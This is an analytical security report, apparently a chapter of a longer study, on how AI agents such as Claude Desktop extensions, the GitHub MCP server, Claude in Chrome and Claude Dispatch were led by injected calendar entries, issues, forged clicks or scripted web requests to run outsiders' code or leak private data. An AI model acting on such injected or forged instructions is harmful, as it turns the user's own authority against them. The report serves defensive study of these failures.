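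That percentage cannot be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the sample included only servers that support automatic registration. It suggests that developers who adopted the feature rarely secured it well, which supports the decision to deprecate it. The study examined servers against rules that predate July 2026, so it cannot show whether the newer checks have helped.

Of the 119 servers tested, 81 (68%) also acted as OAuth clients of an outside service, so the proxy arrangement that the guidance warns about is common among them. The 68% figure does not measure how many of the 81 fail to ask for consent to each client.

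In the same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own assessment, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which criticises the protocol for letting developers decide whether to associate a session with an identity. It adds that many implementations have no authentication, and that those that have it often don't separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. The protocol's July revision has since removed sessions, but the criticism still largely applies because authorisation remains optional.

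The NSA also objects that a server's behaviour can change after a person has approved it, often without renewed approval. Consent for each client would not prevent this, because only the server's behaviour changes. It also would not have prevented the misuse in the agency's GitHub MCP server example. Users gave that server broad access to their code repositories, which malicious or compromised tools could use to read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

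The NSA slightly overstates the problem when it says the core specification has no mandatory requirements for managing tokens over their lifetime. The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 rules already required authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens, which clients use to obtain new access tokens, each time a client that cannot store secrets securely uses one. But the rules only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens, so the agency's broader concern about stolen tokens is reasonable.

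The NSA comes closest to the problem of the originator when it warns of "unverified task propagation", in which one server or agent passes a task to another without proper validation of the task's origin, scope or intent. It also found that many implementations keep minimal logs or none, and recommends recording a traceable sequence of actions across sessions. Without sessions, a server now has to connect those actions through tokens, handles or the optional tracing identifiers that clients supply. Such a log could help investigators reconstruct which program called which, but it would identify the author of a malicious invoice only if the client had also recorded what the model read.

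## Claude Desktop Extensions: a calendar entry that became a command

The attack on the MCP proxy needed no language model, but one was central to a case that the browser security company LayerX described in February 2026. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains how an entry in someone's Google Calendar could lead Claude to run an outsider's program on that person's computer. The attack did not require stealing a password or tampering with any software.

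A desktop extension is a local tool server packaged so that people can install it with one click. The package contains the server's code and a list of the functions it offers. Installing one feels much like adding an extension to Chrome, but Chrome runs its extensions in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. LayerX found that Claude's desktop extensions ran without one and with the user's full privileges. An extension could therefore read files, run commands, reach stored passwords and change system settings.

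### From the calendar to a local tool

The demonstration combined two tools. A connector, Anthropic's term for a link between Claude and another service, read Google Calendar. Desktop Commander, an extension, could run commands on the computer. The researchers asked Claude, in vague terms, to check the latest calendar events and deal with them. One event contained instructions to fetch code from the internet and run it. Claude read the event and passed the task to Desktop Commander, which ran the code.

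LayerX says it did not hide or disguise the instructions and no confirmation prompt appeared. It argues that a human assistant would have understood the request to be about scheduling. That seems right, but the request's vague wording matters because the person had asked Claude to act on the events, not only to read them. LayerX calls the attack reliable without saying how many times it tried it, although it notes that small changes in wording can greatly alter what a model does.

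The stranger's text became dangerous because the model could pass it from the calendar connector, which could not run programs, to Desktop Commander, which could run them but did not read the calendar itself. LayerX found no built-in rule against this.

LayerX says the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but does not explain how it counted them. The 50 extensions may not be equally dangerous, since the attack LayerX demonstrated needs both a tool that can run commands and a connector that brings in text from strangers.

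LayerX also gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to compare flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0. The score is debatable because version 3.0 allows a 10.0 only if the attack needs no participation from the victim, and here the person had to ask Claude about their calendar. Counting that as participation would lower the score to 9.6, which is still critical.

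### The four questions applied to the calendar entry

The attack used the person's own authority, because Desktop Commander ran under their account.

Whoever wrote the event chose the action and the program to run. The person using Claude only asked for the calendar to be dealt with, and the model selected the tool.

The client application had some evidence about the originator, because it had received the event as a result from the calendar connector and so had a record that the text came from outside. But, as in the invoice example, Desktop Commander received only a tool call from its usual client.

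The operating system checked which account was running the command, and it was the right one. The client application could also have asked the user to approve the command. An Anthropic spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts. LayerX does not describe the approval settings in its test, so its report and Anthropic's statement may both be correct.

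### Why Anthropic declined to fix it

LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which replied that it "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is the set of attacks that a product's designers commit to defending against. Anthropic described Claude Desktop's use of MCP as a local development tool whose users choose the servers and grant the permissions. In CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026), spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said that users' configuration choices and the existing controls on their systems define the security boundary. She advised the same caution as with any third-party software. She also said that prompt injection affects all language models and that Anthropic is working on it.

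The phrase "local development tool" doesn't fit well with Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic offers desktop extensions to everyone who uses Claude Desktop and advertises that they are as easy to install as browser extensions.

The comparison with third-party software covers only part of the risk. Someone installing an ordinary program has to judge whether its maker is trustworthy, but Desktop Commander did what its maker intended, and the harmful instructions came from someone who had no part in the installation. More caution would have helped only if the user had foreseen how two legitimate tools might interact.

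Anthropic's point about approval prompts is stronger, because a prompt for an unfamiliar command would have given the person a chance to stop it. But people who use agents for long tasks have a reason to turn prompts off, and if a product lets them do so for a tool that can run any command, little else protects them.

### Vendor, user or employer

The people CSO Online interviewed did not dispute LayerX's facts, but they disagreed about who should act on them. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said nobody can "fix" an agent's ability to chain tools, because that is what agents are for. He wanted employers to control which extensions their staff install, though he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, who formerly directed cybersecurity risk at Walmart, was less confident in employers. He said IT departments can put limits around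 a program but cannot manage privileges inside it if the program has no way to express them. On his account, an employer could block Desktop Commander altogether but could not allow it only for commands the employee wanted. Fisher also blamed the lack of a common standard.

Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, rejected the argument that agents simply work this way. Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, and then released desktop extensions without one. Paz said he had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that all three ask permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. His results suggest that Anthropic had a choice, but Paz works for the company that reported the flaw, and he did not describe the tests in detail. His colleague Eyal Arazi pointed out that most competing agents run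 inside a browser's sandbox, so they had less power to misuse.

Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC attributed the flaw to a young company entering an unfamiliar field, and said customers should expect such mistakes and protect themselves. Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who must secure each layer.

Responsibility for this flaw is fairly easy to assign by layer. The person can choose which tools to install, and the employer can forbid some of them. Only the client application, which Anthropic makes, handles both the calendar text and the command that follows it.

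### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November 2026 list neither a fix for this flaw nor a sandbox for desktop extensions, though Anthropic could have made either change without announcing it. It still recommends desktop extensions for tools that need direct access to files, the clipboard or other programs.

Since 28 May, administrators on Enterprise plans have been able to choose which connectors, and which tools within them, each role may use. Organisations can also set a connector's tool to run freely, require approval or not run at all, and Anthropic says that users cannot override these restrictions. According to Anthropic, companies can also turn off desktop extensions or local tool servers entirely on computers they manage. Some of these controls may predate LayerX's report, and few of them help people who use Claude at home.

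Such settings also work only if the software applies them correctly. In June, Anthropic fixed a fault that had made Claude Desktop ignore an administrator's default policy for tools in deployments that run the model through another company's platform. A week later, deployments of this kind stopped accepting extensions from local files.

Anthropic has been more cautious in other products. Cowork, its agent for office work, became generally available in April, after a preview that began before LayerX's report. It runs commands and the code Claude writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Anthropic says Cowork tasks in the cloud can reach local files only in folders the person has connected. But administrators who want to keep desktop extensions out of Cowork have to block them separately. Claude Science, another Anthropic application, goes further by running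 local connectors in a sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Custom connectors*. It also initially asks for approval each time Claude uses one of their tools, though a person can turn off approvals for a whole connector.

### The GitHub server in May 2025

An earlier demonstration used the same weakness against an online account. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and publishes an MCP server that lets agents work with them. Anyone can post an "issue", usually a bug report or a suggestion, on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used a demonstration account with a public game project, where they posted an issue that contained instructions. They then asked Claude, as the account's owner might, to look at the project's open issues.

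Claude read the issue, collected information from the account's private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project. The pull request revealed private projects and the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then new, which Invariant Labs considered highly aligned.

Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs said many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs gave no figures, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion. The article also notes that developers could avoid the attack by checking each action carefully.

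The GitHub attack differs from the calendar case mainly in the kind of authority involved. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach private data because it worked through the user's GitHub account. It used an access token, so the attacker could misuse whatever the token allowed on GitHub but gained no control of the computer. A token is also easier to restrict, because the owner could have issued one that covered only the public project, whereas an operating-system account usually gives access to everything the person keeps on the machine.

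In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out, all of which the GitHub server supplied. The calendar attack needed only malicious instructions and a tool that runs commands, because a program running on the computer can find private data and send it out by itself.

Invariant Labs said the server's code was not at fault, so GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need. It also proposed limiting agents to one repository per session, the kind of rule enforced by software it sold. That limit would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also hinder anyone whose work involves two repositories.

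### GitHub's response

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs that agents send to its remote server's tools when they work with public repositories. If the scan finds a secret, such as a password or an access key, the server blocks the call, although most users can override this. GitHub acknowledged that scanning would not stop leaks of other private data. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, since a salary and a plan to move house are not secrets of this kind.

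In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes invisible characters and other concealed text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter is on by default, but it does not remove instructions that a stranger writes in visible text. GitHub also let users enable individual tools, mainly to reduce how much text the model processes. This can also improve security, because an agent without a tool for creating pull requests cannot use one to publish private data.

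The most relevant change was an optional Lockdown mode, which filters text by author. In public repositories, it shows the agent only text by people with push access (permission to change the project's code). This would have hidden the issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but also genuine bug reports from the public, which are often why people ask an agent to look at issues. GitHub therefore recommends leaving the mode off for tasks such as sorting issues or detecting spam, if the workflow has other safety controls.

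Lockdown mode has also had problems. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test in which the server refused to show a developer issues from a project on which the developer was not a collaborator, even an issue whose author probably had push access. The developer's token did not have permission to look up the author's access, so the server returned an error. Refusing is safer than showing the issues unchecked, but it makes the mode impractical for reading other people's projects.

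A more serious fault affected servers that several people shared over HTTP. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server kept using the first user's credentials for everyone else's Lockdown checks, so it could wrongly trust text from an outsider. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected and rates the fault as medium severity (6.0). The fault resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than the attack Lockdown mode was meant to prevent, because the server held authority from two users and applied the wrong one.

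### Is this a confused deputy?

PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* calls the GitHub attack "the classic confused deputy", but the attack would not be one under the definition that Siu, He and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*.

They represent permissions as a set *R* of pairs, each with a party and something it is allowed to access. A confused deputy attack occurs when (*user*, *target*) is not in *R* but (*agent*, *target*) is, where *user* is the authenticated person who began the task. In their example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the company's salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up using its own access.

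The owner of the calendar could have run the program by hand, so the calendar attack does not meet this definition. Siu and colleagues would instead treat it as a possible indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition allows an agent to follow a recipe on a website when its user has asked it to. Whether the calendar attack meets that condition depends on whether running the program was part of dealing with the events. LayerX's reading of the request is the sensible one, and it makes the attack an injection. But the more vaguely people word their requests, the harder it is to say that an action falls outside them.

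This narrow definition helps show which repair will work. An agent that uses only the employee's permissions cannot reveal the salaries, and Anthropic says that Claude works this way, inheriting each person's permissions from a connected service. This repair does not protect the owner of the calendar, because the attacker needed the owner's own permissions. Anthropic also notes an exception for custom connectors that use a shared credential. These can reach whatever that credential can, so an employee might obtain records through Claude that they could not open themselves.

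However, the definition also excludes the MCP proxy attack, which the protocol's own security guidance calls a confused deputy problem. Siu and colleagues wrote the definition for AI agents, not compilers or proxies, but the table applies it to five cases.

| Case | Authority used | Who chose the target | Could the authenticated user have done it directly? | Confused deputy under Siu and colleagues' definition? |
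|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | The compiler's licence | The user | No | Yes |
| Employee asking for salaries | The agent's database access | The employee | No | Yes |
| MCP proxy | The person's access to the calendar service | The attacker | Yes | No |
| GitHub issue | The person's access token | The issue's author | Yes | No |
| Calendar entry | The person's operating-system account | The event's author | Yes | No |

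In the last three cases, an outsider uses the authority of a person who has done nothing wrong. The definition misses these cases because it compares the agent's permissions with those of the person who started the task, not with the outsider's.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to an agent that serves only its user but is unsure what that user intended. The paper argues that this differs from the traditional case, in which the deputy is unsure which principal, or party, it is acting for. The agent reads a web page for its user and then follows instructions in the page's descriptive data, which the user never sees. In 480 runs with a small language model, it sent private information to the attacker about 89% of the time. The researchers had placed that information directly in the model's input, so the rate does not predict how often larger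 commercial systems would fail.

This describes the calendar entry well. Claude had one user, who made a vague request, and by LayerX's account Claude took that request to include running the program. It fits the GitHub case less well. The owner asked Claude to look at some issues, which can't plausibly be read as a request to publish the owner's salary. Claude seems instead to have mistaken the issue's author for someone entitled to give it instructions.

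Hardy's compiler had authority from both Tymshare's staff and the user. The attacker who wrote the calendar event gave Claude no authority, so the word "classic" is misplaced. In both cases, though, one party supplied the authority and another chose how to use it. The calendar attack also meets the broader test that Rajani and colleagues set, because a stranger changed something on the computer that only the deputy could change. "Confused deputy" is a fair name for the result, and "prompt injection" describes how the attacker achieved it.

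The confusion arose in the model, and the client application passed the resulting call to Desktop Commander, which served the client it was meant to serve. As in the invoice case, Hardy's remedy is limited here because Claude already held every capability the attack needed. Capabilities would have helped if the client application had withheld Desktop Commander while Claude was dealing with the calendar. When a task needs both tools, the software has to track which text influenced each call, as the defences in a later section do by labelling untrusted data.

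## Claude in Chrome: three disclosed failures to identify the sender

In the calendar attack, Claude read a stranger's text and acted on it. Three security companies found that Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could fail at an earlier step. Ordinary code in the extension let outsiders send Claude requests that appeared to come from the user, so Claude had no stranger's text to be suspicious of.

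Claude in Chrome opens Claude in a panel beside the web page. Claude can read the page, click, type and move between sites, using the accounts the person is already signed in to. Its authority can therefore cover mail, documents and source code. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the company released the extension to 1,000 users on 26 August 2025 and opened a beta to all paying subscribers on 18 December. Koi Security, which made the first disclosure, put the number of users at more than three million.

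The extension also accepted messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. One kind of message started a demonstration for new users and could carry a prompt that the extension passed directly to Claude. Anthropic tightened the rules for outside requests after each of the first two reports, but the checks still did not identify the sender.

| Disclosure | Versions | What the extension relied on | What the attacker needed |
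|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, March 2026 | Before 1.0.41, by Koi's account | Any address under claude.ai | A flaw in a page at such an address, and a visit to a malicious website |
| LayerX, May 2026 | 1.0.69 and 1.0.70 | The exact address claude.ai | A second extension that could run a script on claude.ai |
| Manifold Security, July 2026 | 1.0.72 to 1.0.80 | A click on a claude.ai page | A second extension that could run a script on claude.ai |

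All three companies sell security products, so they benefit when extensions look dangerous. Koi's report ends by offering a demonstration of its software for monitoring extensions. OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* describes Manifold as an AI security firm. Manifold's findings have the best independent support, because The Hacker News inspected the extension's code and found both faults Manifold had described. The main support for the other two reports is Anthropic's response. The researchers say Anthropic confirmed Koi's report within a day and told LayerX that it already knew of the problem.

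### A supplier's code at a trusted address

Until January 2026, the extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, meaning any domain ending in .claude.ai. This was safe only if Anthropic controlled every script on those domains.

One claude.ai subdomain hosted code from Arkose Labs, Anthropic's CAPTCHA supplier. Koi found an old version of this code still online, with a flaw that let other websites run their own scripts on the subdomain. The browser correctly reported that such a script came from a claude.ai subdomain, and the extension passed the script's prompt to Claude as the user's request.

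A victim who had the extension installed only had to visit a malicious page. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker gained lasting access to a Google account's mail, files and contacts. Koi says no permission prompt appeared, so the default settings apparently didn't prevent the attack, although Koi doesn't describe the settings it used.

Arkose's flaw would have mattered much less at an address with no special privileges. By accepting messages from all of claude.ai, Anthropic made the safety of people's browsers depend on all the code suppliers had there, including code they had already replaced.

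Koi reported the problem on 26 December 2025. On 15 January, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from the exact domain claude.ai, and three days later Koi confirmed that its demonstration no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report but soon reopened it because the flaw in the CAPTCHA code still exposed people with older versions of the extension. Arkose fixed that flaw on 19 February.

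Koi praised Anthropic's speed and advised people to use version 1.0.41 or later. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* found no Anthropic release note confirming that 1.0.41 was the first safe version.

### Another extension's script on claude.ai

After the January repair, the extension could verify that a message came from claude.ai, but not which script on the page had sent it. If another extension placed a script in the page's own environment, that script had the same origin as Anthropic's scripts.

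LayerX, the company that reported the calendar attack, demonstrated this in version 1.0.69, which Anthropic had released on 22 April, and named the flaw "ClaudeBleed". In its tests, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied source code from a private GitHub repository. Claude also summarised the person's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

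This attack was harder to arrange than Koi's because the victim first had to install a malicious extension. An extension with access to every website could read someone's mail without Claude's help. The flaw matters most when the extension can reach only claude.ai, because Claude then lets it use the victim's accounts on other sites. LayerX says its extension needed no special permissions, which would make it more likely to pass a store's review.

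Installing only reputable extensions offers some protection, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers have hijacked or bought legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to existing users.

#### Approvals that anyone could supply

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but the malicious script could send the confirmation through the same channel as the request. LayerX also found that Claude would eventually accept a general approval even after asking for a specific answer. An approval that isn't tied to a specific action is weak evidence of consent, because the person may have meant it for something else or someone else may have sent it. LayerX recommends single-use approvals that each cover one action. A later section covers approvals that a person signs for a single action.

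Claude was firmer about sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. It consistently declined until LayerX changed the page so that the sharing control looked harmless. In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims'*, Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, called this the most sophisticated part of the attack, because Claude's actions then "looked legitimate from the inside". He argued that monitoring an agent's prompts is therefore not enough. Two months later, he published the third disclosure.

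#### The May repair

LayerX reported the fault on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it was already tracking the issue and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but added approval requests in Claude's side panel. Chrome isolates the panel from other extensions, so a malicious extension could not click them.

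In version 1.0.70, this stopped the original attack for people who used the default mode, "Ask before acting", but LayerX reported two gaps. The attack still worked in "Act without asking", a mode for people who want Claude to work without interruption, because that mode showed no approval requests. According to LayerX, a malicious extension could also open a separate session without approvals, even if the person had chosen to be asked.

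LayerX proposed that the website authenticate its messages to the extension, for example by signing them, and that the extension accept messages only from named extensions. But a script running as part of the page may be able to use whatever the page uses to sign messages, and if the extension accepted messages only from other extensions, claude.ai could no longer contact it. Removing the message route, as Anthropic first said it would, seems more reliable, although Anthropic would then have had to rebuild or drop the demonstration for new users.

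### Nine permitted tasks and a forged click

Later in May, Anthropic stopped web pages from supplying their own prompts. A page could choose only from nine tasks whose wording was built into the extension. According to The Hacker News, three were practice exercises, three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

This greatly reduced what an attacker could do. For example, a malicious extension could no longer tell Claude to send a file to an address the attacker chose. But some of the tasks did more than read. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes one task that finds promotional messages in the person's inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another that changes sales records in Salesforce.

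A task began when the extension detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai. The extension checked that the task was one of the nine, but not that a person had clicked. Browsers mark each click as coming from the user's input or from a script, but the extension ignored this mark. Another extension could therefore start a task by producing the click itself. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the May repair changed which tasks could be requested without restricting who could request them.

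In the first two cases, the extension checked the origin, but the origin did not identify who had written the script. In Manifold's case, the browser supplied better evidence, but the extension did not use it. Sharma says one line of code would make the extension reject forged clicks. That fix would be worthwhile, though a genuine click does not show that the person understood what would follow.

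A forged click could load the Gmail task into Claude's panel, but in the default mode the person had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and might well notice that they had not started it. In "Act without asking", Claude carried out the task immediately. Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking".

#### A permission setting in the panel's address

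Manifold also found that the side panel took its permission mode from its web address. With one setting, the panel started without approvals, and a warning banner appeared only after the session began.

In July, The Hacker News found no direct way for an outsider to use this, because only Claude in Chrome could construct the address. LayerX had reported in May that another extension could start a session without approvals, so Anthropic may have closed that route by July. Anthropic said the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is a reasonable answer for the version Manifold examined, but a later fault elsewhere in the extension could still remove the approval step. Manifold recommends that the panel always start in the mode that asks for approval.

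#### "Resolved" without a visible change

On 21 May, Manifold reported both problems in version 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said that the trust problem behind the forged click was covered by LayerX's earlier report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix".

Anthropic marked its internal report on the problem as resolved before 9 June. But when Manifold examined version 1.0.80 on 7 July, eight releases after its first report, the relevant code had not changed. The Hacker News confirmed this by searching all 90 of the extension's code bundles. As of 14 July, it had found no patch or advisory from Anthropic. It noted that outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

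LayerX calls the extension a confused deputy, and the term fits better here than in the calendar case. The extension was a conventional program that took requests from both the person and a website, and used the person's accounts to carry out either. Developers can fix such a program, as they could fix Hardy's compiler. Manifold classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but that label is less convincing because Anthropic had written every word of the nine tasks. Manifold also got the same result with three different Claude models, so the fault lay in the extension.

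### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Google had a related problem with Gemini, its AI assistant. Chrome can show Gemini in a side panel, which loads the same web application available in an ordinary tab. In the panel, Chrome lets the application read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone.

Unit 42 found that a malicious extension could insert its own code into the application as the Gemini panel loaded it. The extension needed only a permission to alter web traffic, which ad blockers commonly use. Its code could then use everything Chrome had made available to the panel, including the camera and microphone, without the victim's consent. The victim only had to have the extension installed and open the panel.

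Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini application in an ordinary tab, where the application has no special abilities. Google mistakenly let them alter it in the panel as well. As with Claude in Chrome, a correct web address was poor evidence of who had written the code. The consequences were more direct with Gemini because the attacker's code could use the camera or read files itself. An attacker exploiting Claude's extension had to send requests through Claude, which sometimes refused or asked for approval.

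Unit 42 reported the fault, now catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, in Chrome 143 according to SecurityWeek. Unit 42's report also recommends Prisma Browser, which its parent company Palo Alto Networks sells, as protection against this type of attack.

Other browsers had similar weaknesses. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security described "BragJack", a set of attacks in which one malicious extension took control of AI assistants in five products. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists them as Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the extension needed only the permissions of an ordinary ad blocker in all five. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and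 Trent says other vendors paid rewards for the reports.

### Claude in Chrome after general release

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on 26 August 2026. By then, it had fixed the fault Koi found and had stopped web pages from sending the free-form prompts LayerX used. It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the forged-click fault. Neither Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* nor the late-November version of its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* mentions a fix, and neither warns that another extension could send Claude requests.

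Anthropic may have fixed the problem without announcing it. It has also changed the side panel considerably since July, and on several paid plans the panel now runs as a Cowork session. Manifold's tests therefore cannot show whether the current extension is vulnerable, and neither does BragJack. Weizman published BragJack after the release, but it includes the Gemini fault that Google had fixed in January, so some of the work is much older.

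The default setting has also changed. The new panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which Claude carries out actions it assesses as lower-risk and stops or asks about others. People can choose "Manually approve" to review every action, and Anthropic says the panel remembers their choice.

Automatic approval may be safer than a person who has grown used to clicking "yes". But the old default had an advantage when a request was forged, because it showed people a task they had not started. If the forged click still works, the new default might let Claude read someone's mail without asking, though nobody has published a test of this.

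#### What Anthropic's tests measure

Anthropic now uses two additional defences against prompt injection. Probes scan web pages, emails and documents before Claude acts on them, and warn Claude if they detect a likely attack. A separate program, called a classifier, then compares each proposed action with the person's original request and blocks the action if the two do not match.

Anthropic tested these defences with attacks from professional security testers. Its success rates count only attacks in which Claude encountered the malicious text.

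| Model | Defences beyond the model's training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | The probes available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

These results suggest a large improvement in both the models and the defences around them. Anthropic says it checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all involved low-severity situations. But it ran the tests itself, and it still says on its safety page that the risk "is not zero" because new kinds of attack may appear. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the security company Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat conference in August that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could turn Claude in Chrome and four competing products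 against their users. The demonstration came before the general release, so it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's figures.

#### Injected text and forged requests

These tests place malicious instructions in material that Claude reads while working for a user, so even a perfect score would not show that Claude can identify who sent a request. In the three disclosed attacks, the instruction reached Claude as if the user had sent it. Weizman calls this "prompt forcing", to distinguish it from prompt injection.

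The probes would have little to detect, because they examine web content and the forged request is not part of it. Anthropic wrote the text of the nine permitted tasks, and it contained nothing malicious.

The classifier checks whether an action matches the original request, so it depends on the extension correctly recording which request came from the person. If the extension records a forged request to read someone's mail as the original, the classifier will find that reading the mail matches it, even though the person never asked for that.

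Both defences could still limit the damage. Anthropic says the automatic screening also considers how risky an action is, so it might block a dangerous action regardless of who requested it. Claude also asks for permission before visiting financial sites and before certain actions, such as downloading a file. They are less useful when the forged request is for something people often ask Claude to do, such as summarising their email.

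Identifying the sender would not prevent prompt injection either. In the invoice example, the request came from the person, and the stranger's text entered later. A browser agent needs to establish who made the original request and prevent other text from replacing it.

Anthropic's safety page holds people responsible for everything Claude does in the browser "on your behalf". That is easier to justify when the person made a careless request than when another extension made the request in their name. Anthropic's advice to use trusted websites would not have stopped LayerX's or Manifold's attack, since both used claude.ai. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman argues that a signed-in web session is not by itself evidence that the user authorised a command. He says the same weakness affects Cowork sessions, and he demonstrated it with Claude Dispatch, which let people send commands from claude.ai to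 a desktop computer.

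## Claude Dispatch: commands from a web session to a desktop computer

Weizman's demonstration went further than the attacks on Claude in Chrome, because an extension that could act only on a web page caused a program to run on the user's computer. This was possible because the Dispatch feature lets people give tasks to Claude on their desktop computer while they are away from it.

Anthropic introduced Dispatch on 17 March 2026 as a research preview. The person describes the result they want, usually in a message from their phone. An agent on the desktop divides the work into tasks and runs each one as a session of Cowork or Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude can use the files, connectors and plugins the person has set up on the desktop. It can also operate other applications on the screen.

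That help page describes Dispatch as a conversation people can reach from their phone or desktop. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website showed no link to the feature, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), but a script can contact Dispatch without one.

### From the web page to the operating system

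The extension had little authority of its own. It needed permission to run scripts on claude.ai, which let it read what the person saw there and act through their account. Weizman already considers that a serious compromise, but this permission does not let an extension start programs on the computer. The Hacker News notes that a legitimate extension with a compromised update or a security flaw would also have been enough for the attack.

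The session was evidence that somebody had signed in to the account in that browser, possibly days earlier, but not that the person was at the keyboard. Scripts on the page can use the same session, so Anthropic's servers could receive the same proof of identity whether the person typed an instruction or the extension submitted it.

Dispatch treated the instruction as if it came from the user. The attack also required the user to be signed in to Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on, and the computer to be awake with the application open. The user had therefore agreed to let Claude work remotely, perhaps weeks earlier, but had not asked for this task.

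Claude then installed a software package, using the authority the person had given it on the computer. Dispatch's last safeguard is to ask the person for approval when a task needs permission, for example to run a command. Anthropic says Dispatch refuses the action if nobody responds within ten minutes. In the test, the prompts appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve its own requests before the time limit expired, even if the person was away.

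In one respect, this is a clearer example of a confused deputy than Claude in Chrome, because no amount of website access would have let the extension install software on the computer. It could do that only through Claude Desktop, much as Tymshare's user could change the billing file only through the compiler.

Siu and colleagues' definition fits this case poorly because they assume that the authenticated user began the task. Here the extension began it, so comparing the account owner's permissions with the agent's cannot reveal the fault.

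Anthropic's guide explains that when Dispatch starts a Claude Code task in a folder that Cowork can also reach, the task ignores the folder's own settings, including its permission rules, because an earlier Cowork task could have changed them. This is a sensible precaution against an agent loosening its own restrictions. Instructions from claude.ai needed similar caution, since a script could have written them.

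### What the test covered

Forever Security ran the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer, and the package it installed only opened the Calculator application. This proved that a web page could cause a program to run. The wider consequences in Weizman's report have less support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An extension can make Claude Desktop run a program on the same computer | Shown with a harmless program |
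| The program could steal files or install a backdoor | Inferred from Claude's permissions on the computer |
| An extension can reach Claude Desktop on a second computer | Described, but not shown |
| An extension on a home computer can reach a work laptop | Described, but not shown |
| Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack | Asserted, with a follow-up post planned |

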